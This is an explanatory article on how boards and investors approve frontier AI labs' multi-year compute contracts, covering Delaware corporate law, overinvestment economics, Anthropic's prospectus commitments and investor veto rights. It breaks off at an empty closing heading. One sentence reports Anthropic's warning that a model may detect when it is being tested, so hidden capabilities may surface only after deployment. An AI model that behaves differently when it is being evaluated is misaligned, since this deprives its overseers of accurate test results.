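# How boards and investors approve the largest AI training investments

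## Who normally approves a company's largest investments

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Training and running those models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. The labs mostly obtain them through compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease computing capacity, usually over several years. Many are take-or-pay, meaning the lab owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic's 2026 prospectus listed $900.9 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, compared with revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of that year.

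In American companies, the board of directors nearly always decides whether to approve a contract of that size, under much the same legal rules as for the purchase of a factory. The labs have altered this arrangement with trusts, foundations, founders' shares and investor contracts. Some people argue that when several large investors can each block a decision, a lab is less likely to overinvest, meaning to spend on projects that will return less to its shareholders than they cost. To judge that argument, one needs to know that investors in an ordinary company can block very little.

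### Buying compute, training a model and releasing it

A lab decides at least three times whether to build a model, and different people may be in charge each time.

The company signs the compute contract first, when the models that will run on the chips may not even be planned yet. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. The contract is also the hardest of these decisions to undo because it is a promise to an outside company.

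Starting a training run is a choice about how to use capacity the lab already controls. Anthropic runs its chips as one pool for training, research and serving customers, and it does not disclose how it divides them. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of its compute costs in the first half of 2026. A new run may need no new contract, and Delaware's corporation statute does not require board approval for it. Much of the cost is also sunk by then, so cancelling a run frees the chips for other work but does not reduce the bill for them.

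Release comes last, when the lab has a finished model and test results. Those results may not show everything the model can do. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that unexpected capabilities may emerge in training but not become apparent until after deployment, and that a model may detect when it is being tested. Anthropic also told investors in the draft that new releases drive revenue, so holding a model back can reduce the company's income.

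Power over one of these decisions does not give someone power over the others. A shareholder who fears the money will be wasted has to act before the lab signs the contract for the chips. If a director blocks a release on safety grounds, the lab still owes the same payments but has less income to meet them. A board that refuses a new compute contract does not stop training on the chips already installed.

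### The Delaware default

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its rules are the usual baseline. The central rule, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, is that the board manages the company's business, or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders provide money but do not run the company. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, calls this a cardinal precept of Delaware law and traces it to *Aronson v. Lewis*, a 1984 case.

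A board that meets a few times a year cannot negotiate every purchase, so companies typically let officers sign contracts up to a set value and require the board's consent above it. Delaware law doesn't specify that value, but the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter provides that any authority a company gives an officer remains subject to the board's power to manage.

Shareholders vote on a short list of matters.

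| Decision | Do shareholders vote by default? |
|---|---|
| Electing directors | Yes, each year; the candidates with the most votes win |
| Removing directors | Yes, by a majority of the voting shares, but only for cause if directors serve staggered terms |
| Amending the charter | Yes, once the board has proposed the change; sometimes one class of shares votes separately as well |
| Merging with another company | Usually |
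| Selling all or substantially all assets | Yes, by a majority of the outstanding voting shares |
| Mortgaging or pledging assets | No |
| Borrowing money | No |
| Buying or leasing chips, data centres or cloud capacity | No |

Shareholders must therefore vote on a sale of the business but not on a purchase, however large. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022), Delaware courts read "substantially all" to mean assets vital to the company, sold in a deal that is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. A giant compute contract at a young lab could fit much of that description, but its shareholders would still have no vote, because the rule in the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* covers only what a company disposes of. The same subchapter lets a board pledge the company's property to a lender without asking shareholders,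 unless the charter requires their approval.

Shareholders can get an indirect say through the financing. A charter caps the number of shares a company may issue, and under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* the board generally needs a shareholder vote to raise the cap. A lab that has used up its authorised shares and wants to pay for chips with new stock must first ask shareholders to raise the cap.

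### How courts treat a bad investment

When shareholders sue over a decision that lost money, Delaware judges begin by presuming that the directors acted properly, a principle called the business judgment rule. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that later looks unwise, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board made it with due care and in good faith.

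Judges assess due care by looking at how the directors reached their decision. They consider how long the directors had with the material, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they sought expert advice, and they intervene only for gross negligence. Directors may rely in good faith on the company's officers and on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The charter can also free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones. Directors who read a serious memo and question management before approving a contract therefore face little legal risk, even if the contract ruins the company.

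Conflicts of interest weaken this protection. When a director has a stake in the other side of a deal, the deal is safe from challenge if a majority of the disinterested directors approve it knowing the material facts, if disinterested shareholders approve it, or if it is fair to the company. If most of the board has a conflict, approval must come through a committee of at least two disinterested directors. A director does not count as conflicted merely because an interested party nominated them. This rule will matter for supplier-investors, which own part of a lab and also sell it chips or cloud capacity.

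Directors also owe a duty of oversight, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after the case that established it. It has more to do with lawbreaking than with bad bets. During the financial crisis, shareholders of the bank Citigroup sued its directors for failing to see how much risk the bank had taken on, and in February 2009 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, dismissed that claim. Directors breach the duty only through a "sustained or systemic failure" of oversight, such as having no reporting system at all, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's (2009) summary of the standard. Taking risks was Citigroup's business, and the court reasoned that liability for "excessive" risk would have judges evaluating business decisions in hindsight, as Akin Gump's *Risk Management* sets out. Directors of an AI lab who overestimate demand are in much the same position. A board that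 never set up a way to learn whether its products break the law would be more exposed, so the oversight duty probably matters more for releasing models than for buying chips.

### A $50 billion contract, step by step

Suppose a lab with nine directors wants to lease $50 billion of computing capacity. It would pay $10 billion a year for five years, whether or not it used the chips. The first chips would arrive in eighteen months. The chief executive may commit up to $250 million without the board's approval. All figures are invented.

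The work starts with finance staff and the engineers who run the lab's computing. They forecast how much computing training and customers will need, collect offers and compare terms. They know more about the deal than anyone who will later vote on it, including which forecasts are uncertain, what a smaller contract would cost and how expensive it would be to get out. They can't approve the deal, and they can't really block it because the chief executive can overrule them. They influence the decision through their forecast, which everyone above them will use.

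The chief executive can stop the contract alone by not taking it to the board. He or she may also know things the finance team does not, such as what the research leaders hope to train next. But the chief executive does not have the authority to sign the contract alone, though this depends on how the signing limit is worded. A limit that counted only the first year's payments, for example, could let the chief executive sign a contract with small payments at first and a very large total without the board's approval.

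The proposal then goes to a committee of, say, three directors who handle finance. They receive a memo, some scenarios and perhaps an adviser's opinion, all of which management has prepared or commissioned. If two of the three object, the committee will not recommend the deal, although the full board could still take it up. Delaware also lets a board delegate nearly all its powers to a committee, including the power to approve spending. The exceptions cover bylaws and matters that require a shareholder vote. Because a committee may have a single member, a board could lawfully leave a $50 billion commitment to one director, though it would risk a claim of gross negligence.

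At the full board, five of the nine directors make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. Approving the contract takes five votes if all nine attend and three if only five do, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. No director has a veto unless the charter or bylaws require a larger majority or the charter gives some directors extra votes. A single sceptical director can press for better figures or a delay, and can force the board to meet by refusing to sign a written consent, which must be unanimous. The directors work from a summary of what the finance team knew, and they are choosing chips for models nobody has designed yet.

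The supplier can still walk away before signing, and lenders can decline to fund the payments, but shareholders have no similar chance to stop the contract and may first hear of it from a press release. Shareholders who dislike it can vote against directors at the annual meeting that the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* requires, or a majority can remove directors sooner. If the nine directors serve staggered three-year terms, only three seats come up each year, so replacing a majority takes two annual meetings. The company still owes what remains on the contract after new directors join, so shareholder votes restrain future commitments far more than the one the board has just signed.

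### A stake, a vote and a veto

An investor's power over a large investment depends on its voting and approval rights as well as the size of its stake. An investor who owns 20% of a lab through non-voting shares has a claim on its profits but no say over its board. Even with voting shares, a 20% holder cannot elect a director against a united majority unless the charter allows cumulative voting, which lets a holder cast all its votes for one candidate. A holder with 51% of the votes has power over the directors, but not over the investment contract itself. An investor with only 2% can block the deal if it has a contractual right to approve large commitments.

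Each share carries one vote by default, but the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* lets a company create classes of shares with full, limited or no voting power. Founders often use these classes to keep control after selling most of the equity. Mint reports, for example, that Anthropic's seven founders together hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

In a controlled company, a single shareholder, or a group acting together, dominates the board. Under the Delaware Code, a shareholder is controlling if it holds a majority of the votes or can choose a majority of the directors. A third of the votes can be enough if the holder also has managerial authority that gives it equivalent power. Even a controlling shareholder has to work through the board. *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015), from the Delaware Corporate & Commercial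 Litigation Blog, describes a case in which the court did not allow a majority owner to install officers directly. The owner's real power is its ability to replace directors, which gives directors who want to keep their seats a reason to anticipate its wishes.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose board must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are PBCs. A PBC's board could reject a profitable compute contract because of the danger to the public, whereas an ordinary board would have to explain how rejecting it served shareholders.

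The duty to balance is weak, though. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors satisfy it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". That is very close to the test for corporate waste, the one claim that survived in the Citigroup case, over a $68 million severance package. Cydney Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley, quotes the court as asking whether any business person "of ordinary, sound judgment" could accept such a one-sided exchange. A PBC director therefore breaches the duty only by making a choice that is almost impossible to defend, so the test protects a board whether it signs the $50 billion contract or refuses it.

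PBC directors owe no duty to the public they are meant to benefit. Only shareholders may sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At an unlisted lab worth $1 trillion, they would need $20 billion of stock; if the lab were listed, they would need $2 million. Someone harmed by a model has no claim under this duty unless they are a shareholder. Even a plaintiff who wins is unlikely to receive damages, because a failure to balance without a conflict of interest does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says so. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

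Under nonprofit control, as at OpenAI, a foundation without the usual financial motive has the right to appoint the for-profit company's board, and investors cannot vote those directors out. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that mission-driven owners are not new, since a trust controls Hershey and a foundation controls Novo Nordisk. They think those owners' missions largely agree with what investors want, but they see a much sharper conflict at OpenAI and Anthropic, where people whom investors did not choose may decide how much profit to give up.

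Investor contracts can change nearly all of this. In a typical start-up, venture capital firms receive board seats and preferred shares with special privileges, and the board approves the budget (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). Before the ride-hailing company Uber went public in 2019, a contract among its shareholders determined all twelve of its directors (Rauterberg, *The Separation of Voting and Control*, 2021). Some agreements also give investors the right to approve major decisions, and Delaware's statute now expressly allows a company to promise a shareholder that it will not take a specified action without that shareholder's consent. Such a promise binds the company itself, so if it covers large compute commitments, the company will be in breach if it signs the $50 billion contract without the shareholder's consent, even if all nine directors vote for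 it.

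## What counts as overinvestment in AI compute

An investment in AI compute, however large, counts as overinvestment only if its expected return to all the company's shareholders is below its cost. The expected return is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one seemed when the company signed the contract. The cost includes what shareholders could have earned by putting the same money into something equally risky. The return excludes private benefits of control, which are gains that go only to whoever controls the decision, such as the founders' enjoyment of running a bigger company.

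Economists write the test as a net present value:

NPV = Σ E[Xₜ] / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Xₜ is the cash the project brings in during year t minus the cash it uses, E[Xₜ] is its expected value at signing, and r is the yearly return on equally risky investments. A company overinvests if it signs when the sum is negative.

Directors have to compare the cash flows with what would happen if the company did not sign, because a lab short of chips can lose customers to rivals. If refusing a contract would cost a lab $5 billion in lost business, signing it is the better choice even at an expected loss of $1 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. A lab that believes this can justify almost any compute contract, so directors should question the belief as closely as they question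 the sales forecast.

### What a right to cancel is worth

Take the invented $50 billion lease again, and suppose the finance staff see two possible futures. With probability 0.4, demand is strong and the lab ends up $50 billion better off after paying for the chips. With probability 0.6, demand is weak. The lab still pays the full $50 billion but earns back only $15 billion, so it loses $35 billion. The expected result is:

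0.4 × $50 billion − 0.6 × $35 billion = −$1 billion

Signing the lease would narrowly count as overinvestment. It breaks even when the chance of strong demand is about 0.41, so a director should vote for it at an estimate of 0.42 and against it at 0.40. Nobody can forecast demand that precisely for models that don't exist yet.

Now suppose the lab can cancel when it sees that demand is weak, and that this caps its loss at $20 billion, or about two years' payments:

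0.4 × $50 billion − 0.6 × $20 billion = +$8 billion

The right to cancel is worth $9 billion, because it gives the lab a 0.6 chance of saving $15 billion. The break-even probability falls to about 0.29, so directors who disagree about demand could still agree to sign. The lab should also be willing to pay up to $9 billion more for a contract it can cancel. These figures hold only if the lab notices weak demand in time and then cancels, and an executive who championed the lease may prefer to wait another year.

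Approval therefore matters most before a contract becomes non-cancelable. A board that rejects the rigid lease saves shareholders an expected $1 billion, and a board that negotiates an exit clause turns that expected loss into an expected gain of $8 billion. After the last exit date, a vote can no longer prevent the loss or secure the gain. A cancelable contract lets the board decide again, but the lab stays in the contract if it does nothing, so a rule that requires consent only for signing would not cover the decision to stay.

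### Bad luck, gluts and costs to other people

A sound investment can still lose money. If the probabilities in the rigid lease were reversed, with a 0.6 chance of strong demand, the expected gain would be $16 billion and any board should sign, yet the lab would lose $35 billion four times in ten. The original lease, which the board should refuse, would still pay off four times in ten. The success or failure of one contract is therefore weak evidence of whether directors chose well.

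An industry can also end up with too much capacity through a series of reasonable decisions. Suppose five labs each have good grounds to expect a quarter of the market and buy chips to match. Together they buy 25% more than customers want, prices fall, and all five may lose money. Each purchase could have been sensible given what the lab knew, but labs announce many of their contracts, so a board that ignores its rivals' purchases is making a forecasting mistake.

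Socially excessive investment may benefit shareholders while imposing larger costs or risks on other people. The rigid lease is an example if the lab has only $20 billion to lose before it goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy then limits shareholders' losses, as the exit clause did, and leaves them with an expected gain of $8 billion. The supplier and lenders bear the other $15 billion of any loss, for an expected cost of $9 billion. Shareholders would want the lab to sign, although the contract has an expected loss overall.

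Investments in AI compute can harm people who have no contract with the lab. New data centres need grid connections and power plants, and other electricity customers may have to pay for some of them. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centres need, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that it is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing ones. The more serious worry is harm from the models themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives his reasons as loss of control, misuse and economic disruption. An investor with a veto has a financial reason to stop a contract that wastes money, but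 not one that is profitable and dangerous, unless the danger would also hurt the investment.

### Jensen's argument about spare cash

The best-known explanation of why managers overinvest comes from the economist Michael Jensen's *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash left over after a company funds every project with a positive net present value. Shareholders would do best if the company paid this cash out to them, but managers would rather keep it. A larger company brings them more power and often more pay, and they don't have to persuade outside investors to back projects the company can fund itself. So managers spend the surplus on projects that return less than they cost. Jensen's main example was the oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s, when companies with huge cash flows kept drilling at poor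 returns and bought businesses they knew little about, such as department stores. He thought debt helped, because interest payments leave a company with less cash to waste.

The argument fits a technology company with a large, profitable older business. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, can buy chips with money from search advertising without outside investors' agreement. The argument may now fit even these companies less well. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) links to an October report that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a share offering to finance AI.

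Jensen's account fits a lab that must keep raising money less well, because he argues that having to ask for money keeps managers careful. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and its commitments were nearly seven times that, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It will have to pay the rest from future revenue or from new investors and lenders, who can refuse.

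This discipline is weaker than it looks, however, because the lab signs first and raises much of the money later. By the time it asks investors for more, it already owes the payments, and existing shareholders who refuse may reduce the value of their own stake. Investors can also be very willing to buy. Anthropic sold more than 956 million shares at $83 each in its November offering, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026). That comes to about $79 billion before costs. Once the company has that money, managers can spend it much as Jensen's oil executives spent theirs. Take-or-pay contracts commit future cash, as Jensen's debt does, but they commit it to the same spending that shareholders may want to limit.

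Jensen's theory also cannot show that a lab is overspending. If compute has a positive net present value, money spent on it does not count as free cash flow. Determining whether a lab is overspending requires looking at the contracts and at what the chips earn.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic first gave a total in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the updated prospectus it filed on November 2. The figure was about $895.4 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Another amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion.

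Radar Digital reports that $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The total includes leases on facilities that are not yet operating, but excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price.

Anthropic can leave some of its largest contracts much more easily than others. The terms below come from Tom's Hardware's reading of the October prospectus, and the newer amounts for Google and Microsoft come from IBTimes UK.

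| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
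| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | Only for a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft does not deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Partly; either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure a site in time |

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay. If Anthropic spends less than $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it must pay the difference (Mint, *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the total of the three minimums in the November 2 filing at $276.2 billion and notes that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. Anthropic therefore carries the risk of weak demand but does not have to pay for data centres that are never built.

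About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, is less firm. Anthropic includes in that figure both agreements with a termination right that can already be used and agreements that depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance, a site or regulatory approval. Only a termination right resembles the exit clause in the worked example. A failed condition could leave Anthropic without chips when it needs them.

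A termination right is worth less to a buyer when the supplier has one too. Either side can end Anthropic's contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could leave if demand were weak, and would pay about $9 billion for the notice period at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month. But if demand were strong, SpaceX could leave, or threaten to leave unless Anthropic paid more, which would put part of the $50 billion gain in the worked example at risk.

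Anthropic has little flexibility in the first year, when only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due comes from the less firm commitments. The total due that year is slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. The company can pay it, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

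Anthropic's revenue has so far grown faster than its spending on compute. In the first half of 2025 it spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $1.16 billion. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion and had revenue of $16.29 billion. Serving customers took $2.38 billion of the 2026 spending, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of the total went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Existing customers pay far more than it costs to serve them. The return on research compute depends on what future models earn, which is much harder to estimate.

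### OpenAI's targets

The most comparable figures for OpenAI are targets. In February 2026 the company aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and in July its target was $856 billion. The July target and Anthropic's $900.9 billion measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that the two labs are making bets of about the same size.

OpenAI can lower a target without owing anybody money. A target may also include chips OpenAI has not yet ordered, whereas Anthropic's total covers only signed agreements. The periods differ too, because about half of Anthropic's payments come after 2030. The closest match to OpenAI's February target is the $451.6 billion that IBTimes UK reports Anthropic must pay before the end of 2030, though this still compares a plan with signed contracts.

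Anthropic's own figures have the same problem. In September, Reuters saw a draft prospectus with at least $518 billion of planned spending over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). Anthropic signed new contracts after that draft, but the later total also covers more kinds of agreement and a longer period, so the difference between the two totals doesn't measure new spending.

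### Scarce chips or too much optimism

Anthropic defends its contracts by arguing that demand for compute exceeds supply. It told investors in the September draft that future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". In the third quarter of 2026, customers wanted more compute than Anthropic had booked a year or more earlier. To make up the shortfall, it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. That purchase and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. If Anthropic is right about scarcity, its mistake was to buy too little in 2025, and a lab that waits for proof of demand will have to pay more for short-term compute or turn customers away.

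The sceptical case starts with Anthropic's bills, which are fixed for years, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Revenue growth has also slowed, from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects the company to make a profit for a quarter or two and then return to losses. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), Anthropic will pay its commitments easily if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its coding tool and other products is close to saturated.

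Anthropic's payments under the contracts average about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, about $68 billion a year, the company could not cover them. But it has projected revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (2026), and at that level the payments would take about 60% of revenue. Reaching it would require revenue to grow by about 15% a quarter, a third of the latest rate. The contracts therefore depend on revenue nearly tripling in about two years, but not on growth continuing at its 2026 pace.

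The third-quarter shortage is good evidence of strong demand, but weaker evidence that customers will pay for all the compute Anthropic has ordered. Research and customers use the same pool of chips, so Anthropic could have moved some from research to customers, but it rented more at a high price instead. That suggests it values its research highly, based on a judgement about future models that could turn out to be wrong.

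The price of short-term compute is probably the best indicator of which side is right. While it stays above the price in long contracts, chips are scarce and early buyers have a bargain. If it falls well below, labs with take-or-pay contracts will be paying more than rivals who waited.

Revenue per dollar of compute is a second indicator, though harder to interpret. For Anthropic, it was $2.08 in the second quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute spending in the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies spending of about $9.8 billion in the third quarter and a fall to roughly $1.70 of revenue per dollar. That fall is consistent with overinvestment, but also with a compute shortage, since about half of the quarter's compute was bought at short-term prices. The ratio will be more informative in 2027, when cheaper contracted capacity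 arrives, because a continued fall then would mean that demand is not keeping up.

From spring 2027, Anthropic can give notice on the SpaceX contract and stop paying $3.1 billion a month. If it stays at the current price, it presumably still thinks the chips are worth the money. If it leaves without replacing them, that would suggest it ordered more than it needed.

Strong results would not prove that every contract was worth signing, because a very profitable lab can still lose money on its last $50 billion of chips. Outsiders would need the forecasts directors saw, the probabilities behind them, and the price of a smaller or cancelable deal to judge that last purchase. Some of OpenAI's directors have questioned the company's contracts, but labs do not publish the forecasts their boards rely on, so outsiders mostly have to judge from results.

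## Contractual approval rights over large decisions

An approval right lets its holder stop a decision by withholding consent. If the company goes ahead anyway, the decision is invalid or the company has broken a contract, depending on the right's source and wording. Start-up investors routinely get these rights, which are the main exception to the rule that shareholders have no say over a purchase.

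Several other rights look similar but are much weaker. The table shows how each would apply to the hypothetical $50 billion lease at a lab with nine directors.

| Right | What the holder can do about the lease | Can the holder stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval right | Refuse consent before the lab signs | Yes |
| Board seat | Question management and cast one of nine votes | Only if enough other directors agree |
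| Right to information | Read the budget and the accounts | No |
| Right of first refusal | Take the deal on the terms an outsider has offered | No |
| Advisory vote | Tell the board its opinion | No |

A right of first refusal changes who gets a deal. A cloud provider with such a right over a lab's compute orders could match a rival's offer and win the contract, but the lab would spend the money either way.

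### Tesla's vote on xAI

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders held an advisory vote on a shareholder's proposal that the board authorise an investment in xAI, an AI company run by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Shareholders cast about 1.06 billion votes in favour and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions. Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed with about 43% support. Excluding abstentions, support was 54%. Tesla still agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI in January 2026.

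If the shareholders had held an approval right that needed the same majority, the rule on abstentions would have blocked Tesla's $2 billion investment unless they approved it in another vote. Because the vote was advisory, the rule made no practical difference. The board could treat the result as encouragement, since more shares had supported the idea than opposed it, but it could also have ignored a clear majority in favour.

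### What investors in start-ups can usually veto

Start-up lawyers often begin with model contracts from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American venture capital industry's trade body. Much of the wording is optional, so these templates show what investors commonly ask for but not what any particular lab agreed to.

NVCA's model charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, requires the company to get consent from the holders of an agreed percentage of its preferred stock before it merges, winds itself up, pays most dividends, borrows beyond an agreed limit or creates new shares. The parties can exempt new shares that rank below the existing preferred stock.

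Another is the investors' rights agreement. The version from NVCA (2024) has an optional list of actions that require the vote of the directors whom the preferred shareholders elect. The list includes:

- guaranteeing someone else's debt
- taking on debt that is not in the annual budget
- making material changes to the budget during the year
- hiring or dismissing senior executives
- selling or licensing important technology outside the normal course of business
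- entering a "corporate strategic relationship" that costs the company more than a set amount

The suggested amount is $1 million, though according to the notes, lawyers should adjust it to the company's size. Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every half hour in the first half of 2026.

The October 2025 version of NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* no longer includes the 2024 list among the company's promises, although it still refers to groups of directors whose approval the company may need. The 2024 list is probably the better guide to contracts that investors in the labs signed before October 2025.

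### Whether a cloud contract needs consent

The list does not mention computing capacity, so investors' power to veto the $50 billion lease would depend on clauses written for other kinds of spending.

The limits on debt would probably not cover a lab's promise to pay for chips in the future, because the model charter restricts "indebtedness for borrowed money" and the lab has not borrowed anything. Optional wording in the charter also exempts equipment leases and ordinary bills from suppliers. But if the lab guaranteed a developer's loan to build the data centre, it would need consent under the 2024 list, and also under the charter if the loan took the lab over the debt limit.

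The budget clause can take effect too late to stop a lease. Suppose the lab's financial year begins in January and it signs the lease that month. The first chips arrive eighteen months later, so unless the supplier wants a deposit, the lab pays nothing that year and doesn't have to change its budget. The payments first appear in the next year's budget, which management must prepare at least 30 days before the current year ends. By then the lab has been committed for about ten months, and it owes the money even if the investors' director refuses to approve the budget.

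The clause on strategic relationships is the most likely to apply, but lawyers could argue about what it means. A supplier that buys shares in the lab or designs chips with it looks like a strategic partner, while one that only rents out capacity looks more like an ordinary vendor, even if the rent is $50 billion.

An investor who wants a real veto over compute therefore needs a clause written for that purpose. It could require consent for any contract that commits the lab to pay more than, say, $1 billion over the contract's life, including extensions. The clause should also cover a decision to let a cancellation deadline pass.

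### Who gives consent, and what happens without it

The model charter requires consent from shareholders, while the 2024 agreement requires it from directors. Shareholders can generally use a veto in their own financial interest, but a director must act for the company and all its shareholders, even if a single investor chose that director. The notes to the charter describe a director's veto as a common compromise between approval by the preferred shareholders and ordinary board approval. According to Morrison Foerster's *Maintaining the Balance of Power* (2024), more aggressive investors also push for shareholder approval of some operational matters, often citing this difference in duties.

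A shareholder veto may also require several investors to act together. Suppose consent requires a majority of the preferred stock, and four investors hold 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of it. The two largest can approve the lease even if the other two object. Under the October 2025 agreement, the company and the required percentage of holders can also amend or waive the investors' rights, provided the change treats all investors alike, so a small investor can lose a right without agreeing to it.

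A company that ignores a veto may not have to undo the deal. The commentary in the model charter describes a 2010 case, *Fletcher v. ION Geophysical*, in which a company issued promissory notes without the consent its charter required. The court left the notes in place, reasoning that money could compensate the investor, while cancelling the notes might have made the company insolvent. The model charter now offers wording that makes an unapproved act void from the start, and Delaware courts have since declined to weigh the harms in this way where the parties had used such wording.

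An investor whose veto lacked that wording might therefore win damages while the lab kept paying for the chips. The damages would be hard to calculate because nobody would know for years whether the lease had lost money. The investor's best chance is probably to learn of the contract early and ask a court to stop the lab from signing, so an approval right is worth more to someone who also has a right to information.

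### The Moelis ruling and Delaware's answer

In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery cast doubt on vetoes that companies grant by private contract. The case, *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co.*, concerned an investment bank that had promised to get its founder's approval before taking any of 18 kinds of action. Only the statute or the charter can limit the board's power to manage the company, and the bank had made this promise in a separate contract. The court held that the approval requirements stopped directors from using their independent judgement, as Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post-Moelis Ruling* explains. It also struck down a promise to give the founder's nominees a proportionate number of seats on each board committee, according to JD Supra's *Changes to Stockholder Consent Rights*.

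The court objected mainly to the veto being in a contract rather than in the bank's charter, which shareholders must vote to amend. The bank could lawfully have put most of the same restrictions in the charter. The court distinguished these restrictions from ordinary commercial promises, such as a borrower's promise to a lender that it will not take on more debt.

In April 2024, the NVCA changed its model documents to make several of a company's promises to investors subject to the directors' duties, so a board can depart from a promise when those duties require it. The veto held by the investors' director looked safer. Mondaq's *Moelis Decision Impact On Venture-Backed Companies* notes that a board member, not a shareholder, gives this approval, and that the model charter already treated it as an exception to the usual rule of one vote per director.

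Delaware's legislature changed the law that summer. Pierson Ferdinand's *Moelis and Its Aftermath* calls such a prompt reversal of a corporate governance ruling rare. A company may now grant a shareholder a veto by private contract, but it must receive something in return. Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents and What's Next* (2024) gives the example of limits on the shareholder's actions or share transfers. The contract cannot override the charter, and the directors' duties still apply.

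A lab's board could therefore give one investor a veto over compute contracts without asking the other shareholders. Outsiders might not find out while the lab was private, because a private company need not publish its contracts with investors. Anyone can buy a copy of a Delaware company's charter from the state, and Morrison Foerster reports that managers sometimes ask to move vetoes out of the charter for this reason.

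### Which decisions are worth a veto

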